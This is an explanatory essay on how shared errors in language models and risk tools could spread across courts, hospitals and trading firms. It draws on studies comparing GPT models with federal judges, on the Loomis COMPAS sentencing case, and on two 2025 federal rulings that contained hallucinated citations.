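# Governing language models in courts, medicine and financial trading: the risk of shared errors

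## How one error can reach many institutions at once

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies to the text they are given. Courts, hospitals and trading firms have begun to use them in decisions that can take away someone's liberty, health or money. A court clerk can give a model the facts of a dispute and both sides' arguments and ask for a first draft of the ruling. A hospital doctor can enter a patient's symptoms and test results and ask which diseases would explain them. A trading firm can run every company announcement through a model and buy or sell depending on whether it rates the news as good or bad for the share price.

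Many people who work in courts already use AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly one in three of the 3,152 judicial employees surveyed by Colombia's judicial administration had used them, most commonly ChatGPT. It also cites a global UNESCO survey from 2023 in which 40% of judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used such tools for work, mostly to look up law and draft documents.

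All three professions have safeguards against human error. Different judges hear an appeal, a second radiologist reads a worrying scan, and a risk manager reviews a large trade. These checks work only if the second person tends not to make the same mistake as the first. Language models make that assumption less safe, because a model may go wrong on the same cases as the person who checks it, and on the same cases as the models in use at every other institution.

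The phrase "non-human reasoning pattern" can have a measurable meaning that implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences. It can mean that a model and trained people differ in which facts change their answers or in which cases they get wrong. To test for the first difference, a researcher can alter one detail of a case, such as the patient's age or the date of a contract, and see whether the model's answer changes when the professionals' answers do. To test for the second, the researcher can give the model and the professionals the same hundred cases and compare their mistakes.

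Comparing the lists gives the error overlap, which is how often two decision-makers are wrong on the same cases, compared with what we would expect if their errors were independent. Say a doctor and a model read the same hundred scans and each misreads ten. If their errors are unrelated, they should both fail on about one scan, a double-fault rate of 1%. If they fail on the same ten scans, the rate is 10% and the doctor's check catches none of the model's errors. If they fail on entirely different scans, the rate is zero and every mistake shows up as a disagreement that somebody can look into. So a model that makes different errors from humans can be a good partner for a doctor, but it can also be risky for every hospital to buy the same one, because they would all be exposed to the same errors.

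### Ten hospitals and one patient

Correlated failure is when several institutions fail together because their decisions share a cause. One such cause is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

Suppose ten hospitals each miss 5% of cases of a disease and, for simplicity, all ten examine the same patient, who has it. The expected number of misses is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, whether the hospitals err independently or identically, because expected values add in either case. But the chance that all ten miss the disease depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten hospitals follow the same model and so make the same errors, it is 5%,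 and a patient missed by one hospital would also be missed by the other nine.

For 95% of patients, all ten identical hospitals get the diagnosis right, compared with about 60% when errors are independent. An audit at any one hospital would find the same 5% error rate in either case, so detecting the difference requires comparing records across hospitals.

Many patients seek a second opinion, but one from the same model repeats the first. An unusual form of a disease can turn up in ten cities in the same month. If the hospitals' errors are independent, one of them will probably recognise it and warn the rest, whereas hospitals that share a model may all miss it.

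### What twenty opinions are worth

Real institutions fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. For decisions that come out as numbers, such as a damages award, a dose or a price forecast, a standard formula says how much is lost along the way. The variance of the average of N decisions is

σ² [ (1 − ρ)/N + ρ ]

Here N is the number of decisions, and σ² is the variance of a single decision's error, meaning the average squared distance of that error from its mean. The correlation between the errors of any two decisions is ρ, which is zero if they are unrelated and one if they always move together. The formula assumes that every decision has the same σ² and every pair has the same ρ. It comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing the sum by N².

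Only the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks as decisions accumulate. With twenty decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is (0.7/20 + 0.3)σ², or 0.335σ². Twenty independent decisions would have a variance of 0.05σ², nearly seven times lower. The twenty correlated decisions are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about three. Going from twenty to a thousand barely helps, because the variance can never fall below ρσ². Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the decisions share, which the formula leaves out because it covers only the scatter around the mean error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for right-or-wrong answers, showing that adding more equally correlated models does not necessarily drive the error rate to zero.

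The correlation between errors can be much higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) examines 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula, thirty such answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging teams of thirty cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers that were unbiased and independent on each question would have cut it by 74% to 79%. The correlation was lower between answers from different models, at 0.591, but thirty of those would still be equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers.

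The agents gave these answers before they had communicated, and once the model and question were fixed, their leftover errors were unrelated. The overlap came from the question itself, which pushed every answer in the same direction. When Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the agents debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error did not change. Most of the models had under 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models surely estimate better, but the evidence on whether they overlap less is not encouraging.

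### When a more accurate tool makes decisions worse

The calculations so far assume a fixed error rate, but institutions adopt models in the hope of making fewer errors. One might accept rare correlated failures in exchange for better decisions the rest of the time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a model may not improve decisions even on ordinary days, when there is no shock or malfunction.

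In their setting, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human assessor or an algorithm that a vendor offers to both. The two assessors judge independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

This example uses invented numbers and is simpler than their model, but it shows how things go wrong. There are three candidates, two equally good and one bad. A human assessor ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm ranks the bad candidate second 55% of the time and last 45%, and never first. Any firm comparing the two records would prefer the algorithm.

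If both firms use assessors, the firm that hires first makes a good hire 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it takes the bad candidate, so its rival is certain to hire well. If the first firm hires well, one good and one bad candidate remain, and the rival's assessor ranks the good one higher 60% of the time. Together the firms make an average of 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 1.48, good hires. If both use the algorithm, the first firm always hires well, but the second must take the next candidate on the same list, who is good only 45% of the time. Together they then average 1.45 good hires.

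Neither firm gains by dropping the algorithm on its own. If its rival uses an assessor, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's expected good hires from 0.74 to 0.89. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises them from 0.70 to 0.725. So both firms switch, and each expects 0.725 good hires instead of the 0.74 it would expect if both used assessors. They lose a fresh look at the remaining candidates by someone who did not draw up the original list.

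Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general version under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though this leaves them worse off together. Several standard models of noisy ranking meet these conditions, but in one well-known model sharing a ranking makes no difference.

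The losses they calculate are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of about 0.551 from the shared algorithm and 0.552 from human assessors; in another example the loss is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) calls monoculture "not that bad" and proves that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable. But this guarantee requires the advice to rank any two candidates correctly at least as often as incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as the advice departs from that condition, and without a limit on the departure the loss has no bound. A shared model that consistently misjudges certain cases departs from the condition, so the guarantee is weakest where correlated failure is most worrying.

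Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if firms judge applicants independently and very large errors are rare enough, a large market hires almost exactly the best applicants, however noisy each firm's judgements are. If the firms share an algorithm, its errors persist no matter how many firms join. However, more applicants get their first-choice job under a shared algorithm, because someone who scores well with one firm scores well with all. The number left without a job is the same in both cases because the number of posts is fixed.

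In hiring, a candidate whom every firm rejects leaves a place for someone else. Medicine has no such offset, because hospitals have no fixed quota of correct diagnoses, and a patient whose illness every hospital misses does not free up a place for another. However, the two-firm paradox does not apply directly to hospitals and courts, since they do not compete for the same few cases. The value of a fresh look does carry over, because a second opinion or an appeal is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first decision. Traders who all act on one signal face a version of the hiring problem, since the first to buy moves the price for the rest.

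### How alike the models are

Institutions that buy language models from different suppliers may still share errors, because different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one of them, Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had four options, so models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, hosted by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, and agreement was 42%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

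The 60% is the share of joint failures in which both models give the same wrong answer, not the rate at which both fail. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because identical wrong answers look like confirmation, while different ones show that there is an error. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader scored less accurate models too highly because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

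Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were of similar size. Even after allowing for those shared features, pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to happen at many institutions at once. Two hospitals may also have less variety between their models than you would expect from their having different suppliers.

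Mixing models still reduced error in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation experiment. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of one model answering repeatedly, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

Part of the overlap may arise because models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, just as two students can give similar answers without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had helped to write the earlier papers on hiring and on correlated errors, reanalyzed the leaderboard data with a method from exam design that assigns each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement on Helm shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the larger and more varied Hugging Face set, some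 excess agreement remained, and it seemed to be related to who had built the models.

But Jo and colleagues point out that the method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. When they ran it on OpenAI's models alone, the overlap almost disappeared, because any question that all of those models got wrong counted as hard. When they added more varied models, the overlap came back. A low figure can therefore mean either that models err independently or that they are so similar that the method mistakes their shared errors for question difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied to Helm.

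When ten hospitals miss the same diagnosis, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the case is hard for everybody, ten different models will do little better than one, and the hospitals need a better test. If it is hard only for models of a certain kind, a different model or a human reader would help. Finding out which is true requires comparing models with people, and model leaderboards do not include that comparison.

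Critics of AI have also made the opposite complaint, that models agree too little. Models that are equally accurate overall can still disagree about particular people, so the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Researchers call this multiplicity. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested both complaints on 50 language models, using six prediction tasks and four prompt wordings. They found only partial support for each. The models were similar, but people rarely got a bad outcome from all of them, and even rewording the prompt given to a single model produced some variety.

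This is compatible with the 60% figure, because two models can share most of their wrong answers while a panel of fifty still contains one that gets a given person right. That model helps only if the person can reach it. A job applicant might do so by applying to another employer, but a defendant can't choose another court.

Data from actual use fits the same middle position. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records, from 2018 to 2022, from a vendor whose algorithms screened applicants for 156 employers. The algorithms scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and were not language models. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% received a rejection recommendation for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent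 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms without a common screening vendor, where the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independence predicts. In a simulation that ran 939 of the vendor's applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52 models, but applicants would have needed about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of passing at least once, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

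The hiring vendor built different models for different employers, but it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Part of the overlap therefore came from shared data about the applicant. Two hospitals would face a similar problem if they sent the same faulty record to two unrelated models. More direct evidence of how far this holds in medicine and finance comes from thirty-four models that answered the same radiology questions and from language models that traded in simulated markets.

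### Four kinds of rule

Governments can respond with four kinds of rule. Approval before sale requires the provider, the organisation that supplies a system, to satisfy a regulator before anyone may buy it. Duties on the user bind the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. For example, a bank may have to test its models, or a judge may have to check a draft before signing it. Rights of the affected person let a patient or a defendant find out that a model played a part in a decision and contest the result. Under supervision of a whole sector, an authority such as a central bank watches for many firms behaving in the same way. Approval covers one product at a time, while duties and rights apply to a single institution or decision. Ten hospitals could therefore comply with these first three kinds of rule and still all miss the same diagnosis. A sector supervisor could notice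 the shared error if it had the power to collect and compare the hospitals' records.

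## Language models given cases that federal judges had decided

A model and a judge must decide the same cases before researchers can measure how far their errors overlap. Two experiments on US federal judges make this possible. In the first, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 judges an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. In the second, Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 judges a dispute over a car accident. Both teams varied a few facts between copies of the case file to see which ones changed the decision. *Judge AI* (2026), by Posner and Saran, repeated the first experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the second with the newer GPT-5.

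### The war-crimes appeal

The file came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes themselves.

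Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant, which produced four versions of the case (a 2×2 design). Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversing the conviction. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. In the researchers' view of the law, the precedent should affect the judges' decisions but the defendant's later attitude should not.

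The judges, by contrast, were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with 91 law students, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of the students. Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each version of the case. When the defendant was remorseful and precedent supported upholding his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. About 91% of the students and 40% of the judges did the same.

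GPT-4o upheld the conviction about 76% of the time even when the precedent favoured reversal, compared with 98% when the precedent supported upholding it. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding the lower court, which is how most real appeals end. The trial judgment and the precedents were also too long for GPT-4o to read whole, so it worked from summaries it had written itself.

The judges, the students and GPT-4o all gave written reasons that did not mention sympathy. Someone who read only the judges' opinions would not know that sympathy had influenced their decisions, and language models learn from opinions like these. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o absorbed the official account of judging, in which judges apply only the law.

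Several prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like the real judges mostly failed. When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given. When told that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them. Asking it to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment also made no difference.

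Posner and Saran had GPT-4o read Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 thought experiment in which five fictional judges with different philosophies rule on trapped explorers who ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five judges would reverse Horvat's conviction and that one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. For the philosophy that favours looking beyond the legal rules, it gave policy reasons for the result it had already reached.

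Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, an instruction to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step closer to the judges. But the effect they describe is the opposite of the judges', since GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic.

In 12 of 14 further tests across several models and settings, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were tests of GPT-4.1. Newer models were no closer to the judges. Across the four versions, the rate at which Google's Gemini 3 Pro upheld the conviction differed from the judges' rate by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Gemini also differed more from the students, by 33 points compared with 11 for GPT-4o. Some of the gap between the models may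 be because Gemini was given the full file and GPT-4o was given summaries.

### A car accident and two states' laws

In the second case, Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

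In one version, both friends lived in Kansas, the crash happened in Nebraska, and Parker was the more sympathetic of the two. Rodgers later moved to South Dakota and Parker sued him there, so the court had to use South Dakota's method of choosing between other states' laws. That method picks the state with "the most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. In two earlier cases the South Dakota Supreme Court had applied the law of the state where both parties lived, so Klerman and Spamann treat Kansas law as the correct answer, which gives Parker $250,000. GPT-5 reached that answer in all 25 runs, compared with two of the 11 judges.

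If Rodgers had moved to Wyoming instead, Nebraska law would govern, because Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and Parker would get $750,000. Varying the court, the locations and the more sympathetic party in a 2×2×2 design gives eight versions of the case.

Across all eight, Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in 100% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in 50%, slightly below the judges' rate.

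GPT-5 might have seen Klerman and Spamann's article in training and learned the answers from it. Posner and Saran checked by asking the model where the materials came from. It could not name the source, and several times it confidently credited the wrong law professor.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may do better in real courtrooms. Only 31% applied Kansas's cap, although it was the correct choice for 46%. The gap could be due to chance in so small a sample, but the judges may have disliked a cap that would cut an injured woman's damages by two-thirds. Two of the judges in the Wyoming versions avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception.

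### What counts as an error

Whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on how judges should decide cases. Formalists think judges should apply rules and precedents even when they dislike the outcome, so they would consider GPT-5's record close to ideal. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and ideology, and many think that judges sometimes should. A realist could therefore argue that a judge who refused to apply the cap was doing the job properly.

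Posner and Saran decline to call either model the better judge. Their main reason in the war-crimes study is that if GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals, then so were students who had not finished law school, which they find hard to believe. This argument will not persuade a committed formalist, who can answer that the students did do better and that the judges had picked up bad habits from experience.

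The experiment cannot settle the matter, because its only measure of a good decision is the law itself. Bail decisions in New York are easier to score because, unlike most legal disputes, they are supposed to depend on a single outcome, which is whether the defendant will return to court. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) found that a machine-learning model predicted this better than the judges did. They estimated that using the model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

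Part of GPT-5's lead may come from how Klerman and Spamann defined an error. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place of the accident, which leaves judges little to decide. Under South Dakota's standard, judges weigh where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Posner and Saran think a South Dakota judge could weigh these factors and still lawfully choose the place of the accident. In the Wyoming versions, 10 of the 13 judges (77%) followed the law, which narrows the gap with GPT-5 from 48 percentage points to 23, though 13 judges is a very small sample.

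Discretion does not justify every departure from the expected answer. Of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 treated the two friends as living in different states because Rodgers had moved after the crash, but only where they lived at the time of the crash matters.

Klerman and Spamann acknowledged another weakness in the design. The two courts differ both in whether they use a rule or a standard and in which state's law they favour. Judges followed the law more often in Wyoming than in South Dakota (77% against 46%). This fits the common belief that rules restrain judges more than standards do, but judges who simply preferred the law of the place of the accident would produce the same pattern.

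GPT-4.1's results show how hard it is to tell such explanations apart. The model followed the law in every South Dakota run and in none of the Wyoming runs. Taken at face value, this means it can apply South Dakota's vague standard but not Wyoming's simple rule. Posner and Saran suggest instead that it favours the law of the parties' home state, whatever the court's doctrine requires. Testing it on a third court, with a firm rule pointing to the parties' home state, would help to separate the two explanations.

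### Mistakes that judges and models share

GPT-5 made no errors in the accident case, so its results can't show whether a judge would catch a model's errors. GPT-4o's 21 errors are more informative. All were in South Dakota cases where both friends had lived in Kansas, and in those cases 17 of the 23 judges were wrong too. Twelve of GPT-4o's 21 mistaken rulings and nine of the judges' 17 were wrong for the same reason, because they relied on where the parties lived after the accident.

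By a rough calculation, this overlap makes a judge much less likely to catch GPT-4o's mistakes. The calculation assumes that the four combinations of court and accident location are equally common, and that GPT-4o and a judge from the experiment decide every case separately. The judge would then miss 74% of GPT-4o's mistakes, because they all fall where the judges err most. If the errors were unrelated, the judge would miss about 41%, which is the judges' average error rate. The double-fault rate, the share of cases both get wrong, would be nearly 8%, compared with about 4% if the errors were independent. These figures rest on small groups of judges, and a judge who saw GPT-4o's draft might do better or worse than one deciding alone.

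GPT-4.1 was much less accurate than GPT-4o, but judges could catch its errors more easily. It was wrong in every Wyoming run, where most judges were right. A court that chose its model by accuracy alone would pick GPT-4o, and its judges would be poorly placed to correct the remaining mistakes.

### Different answers to the same question

GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the accident case. Earlier models were much less consistent on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 summarize the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per case, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable.

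A model counted as unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In a smaller test, o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 cases, though its fixed settings allow more randomness. Similarly, in *Judge AI*, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions on the war-crimes appeal changed when Posner and Saran reran the model later with settings meant to reproduce its earlier answers.

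A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently each time. A judge who saw only one of those answers would have no reason to suspect that another run would favour the other side. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) warn against treating a persuasive opinion as proof of sound legal reasoning, because models can write persuasively without reasoning soundly.

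Unstable models can still tend towards the same answers. The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, but with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. Each case has two possible answers, so these figures imply that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both sided against the court about 36% of the time, compared with 22% if their departures were unrelated. Siding against the majority is not clearly a mistake when the judges themselves were split. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two possible explanations for the models' agreement, which are that the summaries may have tilted some cases towards one side and that the models may have had similar training.

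Rewording a question can also change the answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 wordings each and got varying answers, according to Kieffaber et al. (2025), who promote a rival system of their own in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. Posner and Saran report that Choi also found substantial disagreement between models.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are more consistent. When Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to tell it that it was taking part in an experiment, it still followed the law every time. But this was one rewording rather than 2,000, and the case, about a car accident, had a fairly clear answer. The result does not show that GPT-5 would be consistent on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases, which they chose because judges had disagreed about them.

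Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide broader evidence in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. Differently trained models kept giving the same answer even when the prompts varied. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. They still predicted the unusual terms better than any group of people tested.

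If different models keep giving the same answer, they probably also get many of the same unusual contracts wrong. A company that had bargained for an uncommon term could then lose in one court after another.

### If every court gave the same answer

These experiments tested individual decisions, so we can only infer what they imply for a whole court system. Uniform answers would have at least one benefit. In the accident case, judges with identical files reached opposite results, and Parker stood to gain or lose $500,000 depending on which judge she got. If every court followed GPT-5, people in her position would all receive the same amount.

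But courts also learn from disagreement. A dissent sets out the case against the majority for later judges to consider, and one of the US Supreme Court's jobs is to step in when lower courts interpret federal law differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that federal appeals courts have issued about 13,000 split decisions since 1950, not counting very short cases, very long ones and those based on state law. If all the judges on a panel followed one stable model, most dissents would probably disappear. Losing parties could still appeal, but the appeal would be less useful if the higher court consulted the same model.

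Posner and Saran make part of this argument themselves. They describe the variety of philosophies among human judges as a possible strength that GPT may be unable to replicate, and they note the realist view that departures from strict rules help the law develop and keep public support. Damages caps are an example of law that judges have changed. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, including the Kansas Supreme Court in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment. A model that applied the cap whenever the rules required it would have treated plaintiffs consistently, but it would not have given higher courts any sign that trial judges thought the cap unjust.

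If every court in Wyoming followed GPT-4.1, all of them could apply the wrong state's law in cases like Parker's, and no conflicting rulings would reveal the mistake. Posner and Saran imagine AI someday resolving some low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Reviewers like the judges in the experiment would catch most of GPT-4.1's errors in Wyoming but let most of GPT-4o's errors in South Dakota stand.

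## Courts that relied on software: Loomis and two withdrawn federal rulings

Judges consulted software long before language models could draft a ruling. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a leading American case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a prison sentence for which the judge had consulted a computerised risk score. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with language models. In both episodes the main protection against a bad output was a person who was supposed to check it.

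### A score that nobody in court could explain

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions.

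The company Northpointe designed COMPAS, which is not a language model, to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The software takes facts from a defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares the defendant with a group of people who have similar histories. It then gives three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

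The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

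Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check whether the score was accurate. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis could read the report's 21 questions and answers about his record (twelve arrests, for example) and dispute any that were wrong, but neither he nor the state could see how the software turned the answers into a score. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and they could not settle the question because the method was secret.

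The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. It held that judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

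Loomis's judge had named the score among his reasons for refusing probation, so he appears to have relied on it. He later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people do not always know what influenced their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy evidently affected the judges' votes, but they never mentioned it in their written reasons.

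The other reasons were also less independent than the ruling suggests. Loomis's judge read his criminal history, concluded that he was likely to reoffend, and then took the high score as confirmation. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores come largely from criminal history, so the score added little to what the judge already knew. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If a record is misleading, perhaps because the police make more arrests in one neighbourhood than in another, it will skew the judge's estimate and the software's score in the same direction.

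### The five warnings

The court ordered that any background report containing a COMPAS assessment must tell the judge about its limits and should include these five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores describe groups and cannot pick out a particular person as high-risk.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
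- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and did not intend it for sentencing.

A judge can't do much with these warnings, because they state that a score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much. The third, for example, concerns a dispute over racial bias. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher-risk by COMPAS. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A Wisconsin judge with a black defendant who scores eight learns from the warning that the dispute exists, but not whether to treat the eight as a six.

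Research on COMPAS also reached conflicting conclusions. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. The department's 2010 report called COMPAS reliable, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it could not evaluate this research, yet it expected trial judges to consider the research when weighing the scores.

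Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. Abrahamson joined the majority but wanted trial judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and how it bore on the individual defendant. She also complained that the justices had not understood COMPAS. At the hearing they had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and they had then refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief when, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

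The majority answered that the warnings help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and that the other limits stop a bad score from deciding a sentence. It also pointed out that the alternative to a risk tool is often a judge's intuition or an official's habit, which nobody has tested either. That is a fair point, and the New York bail study, where a model predicted better than the judges, gives it some support.

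But the majority considered each sentence separately. Wisconsin's jurisdictions used various risk tools until the Department of Corrections selected COMPAS for the whole state in 2012. If COMPAS overestimates the risk posed by a certain kind of defendant, it will do so in every county that uses it. In its guidance, the department predicted that staff would disagree with the score in only about 10% of cases. Each sentence might still look sound on appeal, because each judge would have cited the defendant's record as well. Finding such an error requires comparing scores with later offending across the state, and the court let judges keep using COMPAS before anyone in Wisconsin had completed that comparison.

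### Two rulings issued before anyone had checked them

The two federal rulings of 2025 were unrelated. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Xavier Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT to research the decision. In a letter of explanation quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, Neals said that the intern had told nobody and had broken the rules of both his chambers and the law school. The ruling misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted passages that did not appear in them, according to the news site MeriTalk. It also attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made.

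In Mississippi, Judge Henry T. Wingate issued a temporary restraining order in a civil rights case on July 20. His law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information from the case file for a draft. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people who were not involved in the lawsuit.

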